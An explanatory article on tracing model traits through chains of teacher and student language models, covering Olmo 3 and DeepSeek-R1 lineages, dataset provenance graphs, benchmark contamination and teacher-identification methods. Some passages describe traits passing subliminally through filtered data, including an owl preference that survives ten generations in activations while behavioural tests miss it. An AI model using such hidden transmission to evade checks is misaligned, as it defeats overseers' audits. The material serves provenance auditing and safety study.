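# Tracing a model's behavior through chains of generator models and distillation

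## What a chain of generator models is and what it means to trace a behavior through it

A chain of generator models is a series of language models in which each model writes text used to train the next. Much of the text that developers use to fine-tune new models now comes from older models, which can produce millions of worked answers. A model trained on another model's writing can pick up that model's tone, habits of reasoning, refusals and mistakes as well as its correct answers. If the new model then writes training text for a third, those habits may be passed on again. Tracing a behavior means working back from something the last model does to the point where the behavior entered the chain, which could be an earlier model, a batch of data, a prompt or a written rule.

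### How model-written training data is made

Developers first collect prompts, such as exam problems, questions from public chat logs, or requests a model should refuse. They send the prompts to a teacher, the model that writes the training data, and store its answers. A filter removes some answers because they are wrong, incomplete or in the wrong language. The developers train a student on the rest, usually by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes a model more likely to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Each step from teacher to student is a hop. If the student later answers new prompts and another model trains on those answers, the student has become a teacher and the chain is two hops long. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls such a chain a lineage.

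Tracing follows a trait through a lineage of models. A trait is a measurable tendency of a model, such as a preference, a tone or a habit of refusing. Filters are bad at catching traits. For example, a filter that tests whether a program runs does not check how the teacher explains the program. In what researchers call subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that contains no visible sign of it.

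A teacher can also pass on more than text. Language models write one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and before each token the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a teacher, asked to name an animal, gives "owl" 60 percent, "cat" 30 and "dog" 10. Training on text gives the student only one draw from that distribution, perhaps "cat". Training on the teacher's full token probabilities gives it all three numbers. Each example then gives the student far more information, but the developers need access to the teacher's internal numbers, which companies that sell answers seldom provide in full, and in the simplest version of the method both models must share a vocabulary. Text is also more practical for an investigator, because people can publish, search and filter a text dataset afterwards, whereas probabilities often exist only while training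 runs.

### Data descent and weight descent

Data descent means training on another model's outputs. Weight descent means starting from another model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and training them further. The two are easy to confuse because one model usually has a parent of each kind. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a small reasoning model that started from the parameters of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and was then trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, made by Alibaba's competitor DeepSeek. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates the search for a teacher from tests of parameter ancestry for this reason. Even a perfect ancestry test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would identify only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not the model that generated its training answers.

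The starting point also determines what can persist from one generation to the next. The base model is the model before a given fine-tuning step. In a restart design, every generation starts from a fresh copy of the same base model, so text is the only link between one generation and the next. Vo and colleagues build their lineages this way. In continual training, each generation starts from the previous generation's parameters, and a trait may survive simply because nothing in the new data overwrote it. A trait's persistence is therefore stronger evidence of transmission through text in a restart design than in continual training.

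### A documented chain: Olmo 3 and its teachers

Few real chains are documented. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes the datasets used after a model's initial training as a dense network of borrowings, most of them undocumented. Olmo 3 is a useful exception because the Allen Institute for AI released the models with their data, code and intermediate checkpoints (states saved during training).

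Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning model of the family, writes out a long train of thought before it answers. Its SFT dataset, Dolci Think SFT, holds about 2.27 million examples for the 7-billion-parameter version. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prompts came largely from public collections and that two outside models wrote most of the new answers. QwQ-32B, also from Alibaba, answered the mathematics and programming prompts and those that required exact formatting. DeepSeek-R1 answered the chat and safety prompts and some smaller categories. For one collection, SYNTHETIC-2, the developers reused the existing answers along with the prompts, so readers have to check SYNTHETIC-2's own documentation to learn which model wrote them.

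Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, helped filter the data. It wrote the test cases used to decide which of QwQ's programs stayed in the new Python set, so it influenced the data without writing any of the answers. The developers also dropped answers that mentioned other model developers, and answers whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. They evidently expected such content to pass from teacher to student.

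After SFT, Ettinger and colleagues used preference optimization, which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. For each of 200,000 prompts, they paired a preferred answer from Qwen3 32B with a rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers had made Olmo worse, but training on these pairs made it better. At this stage Olmo learned from the contrast between two models, which fits poorly with the picture of a student copying one teacher's habits.

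The family also contains a clear case of weight descent. Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a written train of thought, started its SFT from the weights Olmo 3 Think had after its own SFT. In a test on an intermediate 7-billion-parameter version, starting from these weights raised the average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8. Olmo 3 Instruct evidently inherited something useful through the weights, which an investigator who read only the Instruct dataset would miss.

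DeepSeek has described R1's own training data at some length, which makes it possible to follow that branch further back. These are its documented links, oldest first, all of them hops on text:

| Teacher | What it wrote | Student |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | Creative writing, role-play, simple answers | DeepSeek-V3 and, through reused data, DeepSeek-R1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reasoning for several thousand prompts | An early checkpoint of DeepSeek-R1 |
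| That checkpoint, after reinforcement learning | About 600,000 reasoning answers | DeepSeek-R1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Answers to chat, safety and other prompts | Olmo 3 Think |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no teacher for its reasoning in the ordinary sense. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base. In this method, a model produces attempts and training favors those that score well, here for a right answer and a proper format. The resulting model reasoned well but mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. The supplement to the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), explains how DeepSeek addressed this. It kept only correct and readable traces, human annotators recast some of them in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more, and people checked the results.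 The text that nominally came from R1-Zero was therefore written partly by human annotators and DeepSeek-V3. As one effect, R1 more often writes "I", while R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek attributes R1's vivid style of reasoning mainly to its own engineering choices, and such a direct link between a trait and a human decision is rarely documented.

For the next step in the chain, DeepSeek sampled several answers per prompt from the improved checkpoint and kept the correct ones, except those whose reasoning contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. Adding about 200,000 examples of other kinds brought the total to about 800,000. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that training on this data started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base. The checkpoint therefore contributed to R1 only through the text it generated, although both models were trained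 from the same base.

DeepSeek reused part of DeepSeek-V3's SFT data for the other 200,000 examples. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote V3's non-reasoning answers, which annotators then checked, while V3's reasoning data came from an internal DeepSeek-R1 model. R1 and V3 are therefore upstream of each other, which is possible only if the internal R1 was an earlier model than the one DeepSeek released. A usable lineage has to link checkpoints, because one product name can refer to several models.

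DeepSeek states that it trained V3-Base on web pages and e-books without deliberately including synthetic text, but that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models. It is not known which models generated those answers or what prompts they were given. A behavior of Olmo 3 Think might in principle trace back through R1 and V3-Base to one of those answers, but no document could confirm it.

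### Four meanings of "where does this behavior come from?"

Suppose Olmo 3 Think refused a class of harmless chemistry questions, and we wanted to know which model it learned this from. There are at least two candidates. The more obvious one is DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the answers to roughly 90,000 safety prompts in the SFT data. Another is Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred answers to nearly 12,000 safety prompts in the preference stage. Even if we established that the refusal came from R1, we would have traced it back only one hop and would still need to find out what shaped R1.

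A separate question is which data passed on the refusal. Even when we know that R1 was the teacher, the source could be its outright refusals, a guarded tone in its everyday chat answers, or many examples that each contributed a little and that no reader would pick out.

One can also look for the root input, meaning the original prompt, written principle, human example or seed dataset at the start of a chain. A plausible candidate in this case is DeepSeek's set of safety guidelines. DeepSeek assembled 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, labeled safe or unsafe according to the guidelines, and used them to train a reward model, which scores answers. The scores then guided R1's last round of reinforcement learning. If the refusal of chemistry questions goes back to a clause in the guidelines, that clause would have influenced R1 through the scores. It may not appear in any text on which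 R1 or Olmo trained, in which case a text search for it would fail.

The final, counterfactual question is whether the refusal would be absent if that input had been different. Knowing the correct history is not enough to answer this, because another source could have produced the same behavior. For example, the refusal could have come from the guidelines even though Qwen3's answers would have produced it anyway.

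An experiment by the interpretability team at Google DeepMind shows that the data question and the counterfactual can have very different answers. The team trained a Gemini base model on 10,000 of Olmo's SFT prompts, with answers from a stronger Gemini model. The student inherited a trait called date confusion, which made it doubt that the year was 2026. About 730 of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. When the team replaced the Gemini answers to just those prompts with Olmo's original ones, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had generated, the trait disappeared. When the team deleted the same prompts instead, almost nothing changed. Whether a trait would be absent without certain data therefore depends on what replaces that data, and the question is incomplete until someone specifies the replacement.

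### A trait and the proof of its origin

Two quantities matter at every hop. Retention is the share of a trait's measured strength that remains after the hop. Attributable signal is evidence, in a model or its outputs, that points to one earlier source rather than others. The two need not fall together, so a strong trait may still be hard to trace.

Olmo's filters show how a trait can stay strong while the evidence of its origin fades. A student that names DeepSeek as its maker reveals its teacher. Ettinger and colleagues removed answers that mention other developers and added 290 prompts about Olmo's own identity, which removes the most obvious clue but leaves R1's way of reasoning intact. A trait's origin also becomes harder to trace when many models share the trait. During R1-Zero's training, the word "wait" suddenly became common in its reasoning as the model learned to stop and recheck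 a step. DeepSeek then trained several smaller models on R1's output, and other groups trained some of those further. A new model that says "wait" may have the habit at full strength, but it could have picked it up from any of these models. Jang and colleagues warn that models linked by distillation (training on a teacher's responses) can be too similar to tell apart, and that failing to find a teacher does not show there was none. They could still trace twelve public models back to R1, though, after others had trained them further.

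In the reverse case, tests of behavior miss a trait that can still be detected inside the model. Vo and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and passed it down through ten generations. When they removed the default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in the test. Their internal activations still shifted toward the owl preference on every test prompt. This shift is evidence of the trait more than of its source. The researchers scored each lineage along a direction computed from the teachers of the other two, so by design the score does not distinguish among the three teachers.

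An investigation therefore keeps separate accounts of the trait and its origin, and starts with the easiest work, which is reading documents to establish the candidates and the order of the hops. If the documents are incomplete, the investigator may still be able to identify an undocumented teacher from the last model's outputs, either by their style or by marks that a generator leaves in its text. The next step is to use theory to estimate how much signal each hop should lose, and measurements on hidden and visible traits to see how much it does lose. Once there is a suspected source, the investigator can replace its answers, retrain the student and see whether the trait disappears. The search for the original prompts and principles comes last because it depends on every link in between.

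## Reconstructing the chain from documents

Nobody keeps a central register of which datasets and models went into which others, so the information is scattered across documents. A dataset's readme may list two sources, the paper behind one of them may list three more, and a training script may mention a model that appears in neither. To reconstruct a chain, an investigator collects these references and draws them as a graph, with an arrow (an edge) from each source to each dataset or model made from it.

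### From a readme to a graph

In April 2026, Li and colleagues automated this work for post-training datasets, which developers use after a model's initial training. They put 83 popular datasets in a queue and had a group of language models process each one in the same way.

The program first checks that the dataset exists on Hugging Face, the site where developers publish most open datasets and models. It uses the earlier of the upload date and the accompanying paper's date as the release date, because some researchers describe their data before they upload it. One model then reads the readme and collects links to papers, code repositories and blog posts. Other models fetch those pages, a filter removes clutter such as web formatting, and the models condense what remains.

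The next step is to extract the sources. Suppose a paper describes a dataset made by taking problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and having a stronger model write new solutions. If the paper also compares the result with a rival dataset, the extracting models should record GSM8K and ignore the rival. Each record has four fields: the source, its relation to the new dataset, a confidence score, and the passage that supports the link. The score reflects how clearly the passage supports the link and how credible the document is.

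Another model merges the records. Papers may use different names for the same dataset, so the model tries to match all the names to one Hugging Face identifier. It also deletes any edge from a newer source to an older dataset and drops claims with weak support. A person reviews doubtful cases. Each remaining source joins the queue, and the search continues until it reaches datasets that have no known source or predate 2020.

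Tracing the 83 starting datasets produced a graph of 430 datasets joined by 971 edges. *OpenDataArena* (2025), from the same laboratory, gives an earlier version of the graph with 70 starting datasets, 411 datasets in total and 941 edges. The later graph has 13 more starting datasets but only 19 more datasets in total, as one would expect if popular datasets share most of their ancestors.

### What the depth of the graph measures

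A dataset's depth is roughly the number of edges between it and its most distant known source. Li and colleagues report an average depth of 2.92 for mathematics data and 1.05 for general data. They conclude that developers of mathematics data keep refining the same few sources, while developers of general data draw on many. For instance, the MATH dataset is a direct source for 19 others, whereas FineWeb, a general web collection, draws on 111 sources.

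Part of the gap comes from the averaging. Datasets with no known source make up 68 percent of the general group and 38 percent of the mathematics group. If these count as depth zero, which seems the natural reading, the remaining datasets have an average depth of about 3.3 for general data and 4.7 for mathematics, a much smaller difference. *OpenDataArena* gives averages of 4.83 and 5.18 for the same two domains. The two graphs are of similar size, so the discrepancy probably comes more from which datasets were averaged than from any change in the data. Neither set of figures is a safe basis for more than a rough ranking.

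None of these numbers counts generator models. The graph's nodes are datasets, and an edge can stand for any of five relations, which differ greatly in what they let through:

| Relation | What the developers do | What can survive from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Direct inclusion | Copy examples unchanged | Questions and answers |
| Chain-of-thought distillation | Keep the questions and have a stronger model write new worked answers | Questions |
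| Semantic evolution | Reword or extend the questions | The sense of the questions |
| Synthetic generation | Give a model old examples and have it write new ones | Topics and patterns |
| Structured fusion | Combine material from several sources | Parts of questions and answers |

A path of four edges could therefore mean that data was copied four times, with no model involved. A depth of zero also doesn't mean that people wrote the data. The datasets that Li and colleagues treat as having no upstream source include GPT4-LLM-Cleaned and a Magpie collection with Llama 3 in its name. The Magpie method has a model produce both questions and answers without any seed data, so the resulting dataset has a teacher model but no parent dataset.

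A graph of datasets also leaves out the student model that trains on one dataset and then generates text for the next. The relation labels are unreliable too. When a readme describes a dataset only as "based on" another, the extracting model infers the relation from context or defaults to "direct inclusion". Some of the links labeled "direct inclusion" are probably undocumented generation, and an investigator who searched only the generation edges would miss those teacher models.

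### How Omni-Math got into Caco-1.3M

The graph is most useful for tracing benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in training data. Omni-Math is a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics problems. Two datasets, DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset and Big-Math-RL-Verified, contain questions taken directly from it. The developers of Caco-1.3M, a large training dataset, used both, though they did not include Omni-Math itself.

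Li and colleagues followed these two paths and then searched the datasets for exact copies of Omni-Math's 4,406 questions. They found 3,502 in DeepScaleR, 2,554 in Big-Math and 1,672 in Caco. The questions found in Caco make up 37.95 percent of Omni-Math. Someone who read only Caco's list of direct sources would have had no reason to suspect this overlap.

Matching text identifies a question's original source better than the route it took. DeepScaleR and Big-Math together have 6,056 matches, so at least 1,650 of the 4,406 questions must occur in both. When one of these shared questions appears in Caco, we can't tell from its wording which dataset supplied it. How to add up influence over several paths is a theoretical problem.

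A path between datasets also doesn't prove that data passed along it, so its sensible use is to decide where to search. TheoremQA, another benchmark, has 799 questions in this count. Open-Platypus contains 564 of them, OpenHermes-2.5, which draws on Open-Platypus, contains 498, and AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, which draws on OpenHermes, contains 371. A different branch runs five edges from TheoremQA to ScaleDiff-Math, but Li and colleagues don't report how many matches they found at its end.

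Olmo 3's developers reused answers from SYNTHETIC-2, whose verified release contains 1,014 Omni-Math questions. The graph links these questions to another dataset, Skywork-OR1-RL-Data. Whether any of them reached Olmo 3 depends on the Allen Institute's own filtering.

Contamination is easy to trace because test questions are long and distinctive. Two people are unlikely to write the same one independently, so an exact match is close to proof of a common origin, and finding it requires no training runs. Questions also tend to survive reuse. Li and colleagues observe that instructions often stay unchanged through several rounds, while the answers depend on which teacher wrote them.

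Behavioral traits are hard to trace through documents because a teacher's habits lie mostly in its answers. If developers keep a dataset's questions and have a new model answer them, the questions remain traceable but the previous teacher's text disappears. A trait such as refusing harmless chemistry questions also has no fixed string to search for. It comes in degrees, may be spread thinly over thousands of answers, and can arise in unrelated models. The graph can list candidates, but the investigator needs other evidence to choose among them.

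### Adding the models

A graph meant for tracing teacher models needs models as nodes. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents ModSleuth, a system that builds such a graph. ModSleuth reads official papers, model and dataset pages, and code, then repeats the search on each source it finds. Each edge has a free-text description of the relationship, because models' roles proved too varied for a fixed list. The paper applies ModSleuth to four unusually well-documented releases: Olmo 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, and DR Tulu, a research assistant model from the Allen Institute.

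The longest chains have eight steps, which can include filtering and evaluation as well as generation. Of the edges that passed a later check, 350 were operations on training data, such as generating, filtering or rewriting it, and only 28 were weight descent. A search confined to base models would therefore miss most of the influence.

DR Tulu shows how a paper can leave a teacher model unnamed. Its main text attributes the training data to OpenAI models, but the appendix also mentions records from ScholarQA, a tool that answers questions from scientific papers. ScholarQA's code calls Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default, so Claude probably wrote some of DR Tulu's SFT data. This is weaker evidence than a log of the actual run, since somebody may have changed the default.

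SmolLM3's upstream model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, helped select training data but did not write it. Llama rated web pages for educational value, developers trained a small classifier on the ratings, and the classifier chose pages for FineMath, which SmolLM3 trained on. Searching FineMath for text written by Llama would therefore miss this influence.

The code also points to other models that may have influenced Olmo 3's behavior. The script for the preference stage of the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model lists datasets whose filenames point to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Other scripts use Qwen3-32B as a judge during reinforcement learning, on prompts with no checkable answer. Anyone tracing a refusal in one of these models would have to consider more than the two teachers suggested by the account of the main SFT and preference data.

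Adhikesaven and colleagues describe their graph as a lower bound and warn that a model may seem to have few dependencies only because its developers disclosed little. If a company never names a model's teacher, the investigator can't find that edge in the documents and has to try to infer the teacher from the student's style.

### Where the graph misleads

Developers often include the same data twice without noticing. Fast-Math-R1-SFT combines OpenR1-Math-220k with Light-R1-SFTData, which already contained material from OpenR1. Li and colleagues measured a redundancy of 5.30 percent in Fast-Math-R1-SFT and 46.48 percent in open-instruct-v1, counting only examples whose instruction, input and output all matched exactly. They attribute the higher figure to the inclusion of a superset, and their graph shows self_instruct reaching open-instruct-v1 both directly and through Alpaca.

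Such duplication means that the student trains on the repeated examples more often than you would expect from a single edge. And if an investigator removes self_instruct to test whether it caused a trait, copies of its examples in another dataset would remain, and the trait might persist only because of them.

Model names can also be ambiguous. A paper may refer to "Olmo 3 32B" where the code loads one particular checkpoint. Treating the two names as the same model hides uncertainty, while treating them as unrelated breaks the chain. Adhikesaven and colleagues arrange possible identities from general to specific, starting with the model family, then size and training stage, then exact releases. They attach each claim at the most specific level the evidence supports. The internal R1 model that wrote DeepSeek-V3's reasoning data, for example, could only be identified at a general level. In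 such a case, it is better to record the candidate as a set of models than to pick the one with the familiar name.

Extraction can also introduce plain errors. Li and colleagues' table of the datasets with the most sources dates FineWeb to September 2021, although Hugging Face released it in 2024. The rule of taking the earlier of two dates may have caused this, since one wrongly matched paper could move a release back by years. With the wrong date, the check for edges that run backward in time could delete FineWeb's real sources from 2022 and 2023 and accept a false claim that a dataset from 2022 was built on FineWeb.

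### How far anyone has checked

Li and colleagues don't report what share of their edges are correct, or what share of the real edges they found. Experts reviewed the low-confidence extractions, but they would not have seen mistakes made with high confidence. In the paper's *Responsible NLP Checklist*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) answered "no" to using human annotators and marked the question about descriptive statistics as not applicable. These answers are consistent with the researchers doing the review themselves, but they don't show how many edges the reviewers examined or overturned. The exact matches in the contamination study independently support the paths they cover. To check the rest of the 971 edges, a reader has to go back to the quoted evidence.

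Adhikesaven and colleagues tried to build a correct graph by hand to compare with ModSleuth's output, but gave up because experts spent many hours on even a single model without producing a reasonably complete graph. Instead, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the evidence cited for each edge, look for corroboration on the web, and mark the edge as verified, refuted or unclear. ModSleuth recovered 1,060 verified edges across the four releases, compared with 314 for the best general-purpose system they tried.

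This is a better check than a confidence score, but ModSleuth runs on Anthropic's Claude Code, so the extractor and the verifier may misread a document in the same way. The check also cannot measure how many edges are missing. On DR Tulu, GPT-5.5 Pro found 46 verified edges with one prompt and ModSleuth's own investigation found 44, which suggests that ModSleuth missed some even in a small graph.

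Another check ignores the documents and compares the data. In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared datasets used for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They fingerprinted each question and searched the datasets in order of release for earlier appearances. When a question had no exact match, they used an embedding model to find questions with similar meanings and judged the proposed matches by hand. If too many questions still had no identified source, they looked for missing source datasets and started again.

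Huang and colleagues traced more than 99.7 percent of 1.45 million items in this way to 20 original sources, such as competitions and websites. Some later datasets had reused material without crediting it, so a search of documents alone could easily miss the reuse. They also found 36,148 items that leaked from mathematics benchmarks, many with small changes in format or wording. Counts based on exact matches, including those for Caco, are therefore probably too low.

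If the true source is missing from the collection, the method may credit a later dataset. Because it matches questions, it can show that a problem came from a particular competition but provides no evidence of which model wrote the solution a student model learned from.

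## Identifying an earlier teacher from a model's outputs

When no document identifies a model's teacher, an auditor can still study the model's answers to prompts. The style of the answers is more useful than their content, because a student tends to pick up the way its teacher opens a sentence or lays out a calculation. Content helps little, since many models give the same correct solution to a problem. AI companies have a commercial reason to want such tests, because they forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI reported attempts to collect outputs for that purpose, as Jang and colleagues note.

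*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to identify which of five possible teachers a student model had learned from, using students built from GPT-2, a small early language model. Picking the teacher whose wording was most similar to the student's did little better than chance. Picking the teacher that gave the student's text the highest probability was also unreliable. Google's Gemma, for example, gave low probability to summaries written by its own student.

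Grammatical patterns worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the small dog" became article, adjective, noun. They then trained a classifier on the teachers' 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech. It picked the right teacher from the students' texts 51 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20 percent for guessing. A classifier based on words and short phrases was only a few points behind on several tasks and slightly ahead on one, so the advantage of using grammar is modest.

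### How SCOUT scores a student

In September 2026, Jang and colleagues used the same kind of signal to build SCOUT, a test that needs only text. The auditor first chooses a candidate pool, the set of possible teachers to compare. The student and every candidate then answer the same prompts (200 in the main tests).

Software tags the words in the first 2,000 characters of each answer by part of speech. Qwen3-8B, for instance, often writes phrases like "let me check", which is tagged as verb, pronoun, verb. Llama-3.3-70B puts its solutions under numbered "Step" headings, which also produce a pattern of tags because the software labels numbers and formatting symbols too. SCOUT counts every run of three, four or five consecutive tags, then averages the counts over all of a candidate's answers to form that candidate's profile.

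Many patterns are common to all the candidates and don't help identify which one taught the student. SCOUT therefore measures how much each pattern's frequency varies across candidates, relative to its average frequency, and drops the 15 percent that vary least. It then computes the distance between each of the student's answers and each profile as one minus their cosine similarity. The distance is 0 if the remaining patterns occur in the same proportions and 1 if the answer and the profile have none in common.

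A small distance can still mislead, because some candidates write in a generic style that is close to everyone's. SCOUT corrects for this by comparing the student's distance from a candidate with the other candidates' distances from it. The calibrated score of student S for candidate T is:

Z(S, T) = (average over prompts i of [dᵢ(S, T) − μᵢ(T)]) ÷ σ(T)

Here dᵢ(S, T) is the distance between the student's answer to prompt i and T's profile. The term μᵢ(T) is the average distance from that profile to the other candidates' answers to the same prompt, and σ(T) is the standard deviation of all those distances. A negative score means the student is closer to T than the other candidates usually are, and the candidate with the lowest score is the predicted teacher.

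SCOUT can also abstain. It names the candidate with the lowest score only if the gap to the next lowest score reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using students with known teachers, leaving out the group that contains the student under test.

Suppose a pool has four candidates and the averages come out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | Student's distance | Other candidates' distance | σ | Z |
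|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.08 | −1.5 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.10 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.0 |

The student is closest to A on distance alone, but so are the other candidates. Its closeness to B is much more unusual, so B ranks first. The gap is −0.4 − (−1.5) = 1.1, so SCOUT would name B at a threshold of 1.0 but abstain at 1.5.

### Results on students with known teachers

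Jang and colleagues first tested SCOUT on 19 mathematics students and 19 conversation students they had just trained. Each was fine-tuned on about 1,000 answers from GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B. The candidate pool held these three teachers and a decoy, Gemma-3-27B. A detection counted only if the true teacher won on two separate prompt sets, each time by a gap significantly above the threshold. SCOUT detected the teacher of 18 mathematics students and 15 conversation students. When the researchers removed each student's true teacher from the pool, so that abstaining was the only right answer, SCOUT never accepted a wrong candidate.

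The absence of false acceptances depends on how many patterns the filter drops. SCOUT accepted no wrong teachers at 15 percent, but at 25 percent it accepted a wrong teacher for 13 of the 19 mathematics students, and at 50 percent it again accepted none. Jang and colleagues kept the filter at 15 percent throughout and describe 10 to 15 percent as a stable region. An auditor with a different pool should recheck the false acceptance rate before relying on it.

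SCOUT does more than match long answers with long-winded teachers, since tests based on length alone identified some teachers and missed others. Differences in the teachers' sampling settings, such as how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, do not explain the results either. When all three teachers generated training answers with the same settings, each of the 19 mathematics students still moved closer to its own teacher's grammar than to any other candidate's.

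Most released models have had further training since they learned from a teacher. To test whether the teacher's style survives that training, Jang and colleagues took two small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B, and twelve public descendants that other groups had made from them, mostly by reinforcement learning. SCOUT chose among ten candidates, including R1. It assigned all twelve descendants to R1 on all four prompt sets, two of mathematics problems and two of conversation. It also assigned both parent models to R1 but chose other candidates for the two Qwen2.5-Math models they were trained from, so the base model alone does not explain the R1 results.

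The mathematics result is more robust, since SCOUT found R1 for all twelve at every filter setting the researchers tried. On one of the conversation sets, it found R1 for all twelve only when the filter removed 10 or 15 percent of patterns. It found R1 for five of the twelve at 5 percent and for one at 25 percent.

The next table compares SCOUT with two earlier methods, as Jang and colleagues ran them. DistillDetect compares the student with an earlier checkpoint, and the part-of-speech classifier comes from Wadhwa and colleagues. Each cell gives the results for mathematics first, then conversation. Where there are two prompt sets, a comma separates their results.

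| Method | Descendants assigned to R1, of 12 | New students detected, of 19 | Wrong teacher accepted after removal, of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12, 12 / 12, 12 | 18 / 15 | 0 / 0 |
| Part-of-speech classifier | 9, 9 / 1, 1 | 14 / 11 | 11 / 0 |
| DistillDetect, correct checkpoint | 12, 12 / 0, 4 | 11 / 13 | 3 / 5 |
| DistillDetect, wrong checkpoint | 3, 3 / 2, 2 | not tested | not tested |

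Jang and colleagues also asked two general-purpose language models to judge which candidate's style was closest. They did about as well as SCOUT on the mathematics descendants but identified R1 for at most one of the twelve conversation descendants.

SCOUT has not been tested on its hardest case, a model that has had months of further training and whose real teacher is missing from the pool. Many real audits would involve such a model. The researchers measured abstention only on newly trained students, and in every test on the descendants, R1 was in the pool and SCOUT had to choose a teacher. We therefore don't know how often it would name a wrong teacher in the hardest case.

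### Comparing a student with its own past

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents DistillDetect, which needs the student's token probabilities as well as text. It also needs a reference model, ideally a checkpoint of the student from before the suspected distillation. The method feeds each candidate teacher's answers to both models and measures the average negative log-probability per token, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well. The candidate's score is the reference's average minus the student's. For example, if the reference averages 1.2 and the student 0.9, the score is 0.3. The candidate with the highest score is the most likely teacher.

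The subtraction matters because some text is easy for any model to predict. In Rawat and colleagues' tests, the student's raw probabilities never identified Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B when either was the teacher, but the subtraction identified the right teacher for all 19 students. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough for the true teacher to rank first.

Deciding whether there was any distillation from the pool was harder. Rawat and colleagues detected 13 of their 19 students with a fitted threshold, compared with 11 in the rerun by Jang and colleagues. All six misses were students of Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't write out long reasoning and left a weaker signal. The method also depends on seeing a teacher's reasoning. When the researchers scored only R1's final answers, they failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven public models they tested. This seriously limits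 the method's use with commercial models that hide or summarize their reasoning.

The choice of reference determines which part of a model's training the test examines. For the twelve R1 descendants, the correct reference is the Qwen2.5-Math model from before the distillation. When Jang and colleagues used the distilled parent instead, the number of descendants assigned to R1 on mathematics fell from twelve to three. The parent had already learned R1's style, so the subtraction canceled most of it and left mainly the effects of later training. An auditor can easily make this mistake, because a descendant's documentation is most likely to name the distilled parent. With checkpoints from several stages, an auditor could also compare references to help find when a teacher influenced the model, since a candidate teacher's score should jump only across the stage that trained on its answers.

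### Recognizing who wrote a text

Research on a related problem, identifying which model wrote a given text, shows how finely style distinguishes models and how much of that style survives editing. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) introduced ATLAS, which starts from one pretrained language model and adds a small set of adjustable parameters for each model family, such as GPT or Claude. Each set is trained to predict that family's text. ATLAS attributes a new text to the family whose version predicts it best, and it caps how much any single token can affect the result.

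ATLAS was right 99.7 percent of the time on the kinds of text and the model versions it had trained on. Accuracy fell to 84.3 percent on later versions of the same models and to 74.3 percent when the subject area changed as well. A teacher's profile therefore goes out of date, so an auditor should collect answers from the version available when the student was trained.

Ko and colleagues then applied ATLAS to six public models with documented teachers, two each for GPT, Claude and Gemini. ATLAS attributed the largest share of each model's texts, from 63.3 to 93.6 percent, to the correct teacher family. The two students of GPT had different base models, which suggests that ATLAS was detecting the teacher rather than the base model.

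Ko and colleagues also tested models with no documented teacher. ATLAS, which chose among only three model families, assigned 93.8 percent of the texts from MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo and 85.2 percent of those from Kimi-K2.6 to Claude, and 90.6 percent of those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. They present these figures as resemblance and do not assume that any distillation took place. Even a strong resemblance could come from direct training on Claude's or GPT's answers, from a dataset written by a model trained on those answers, or from model-written pages on the web. The number of steps between the source and the tested model differs across these explanations, and the percentages don't show which one is correct.

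Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, measured how such passive fingerprints, which nobody planted on purpose, weaken as the text changes. A simple classifier identified which of eight models from different families wrote an answer 81.4 percent of the time. After another model heavily rewrote the answers and formatting, capitals and punctuation were removed, it was right 55.9 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Word choice survived these changes better than layout. A classifier trained on other prompts identified the model behind 95 percent of arguments and pieces of advice but only 36 percent of rewriting exercises, where the source text determines most of the answer. Open-ended prompts are therefore better for an audit.

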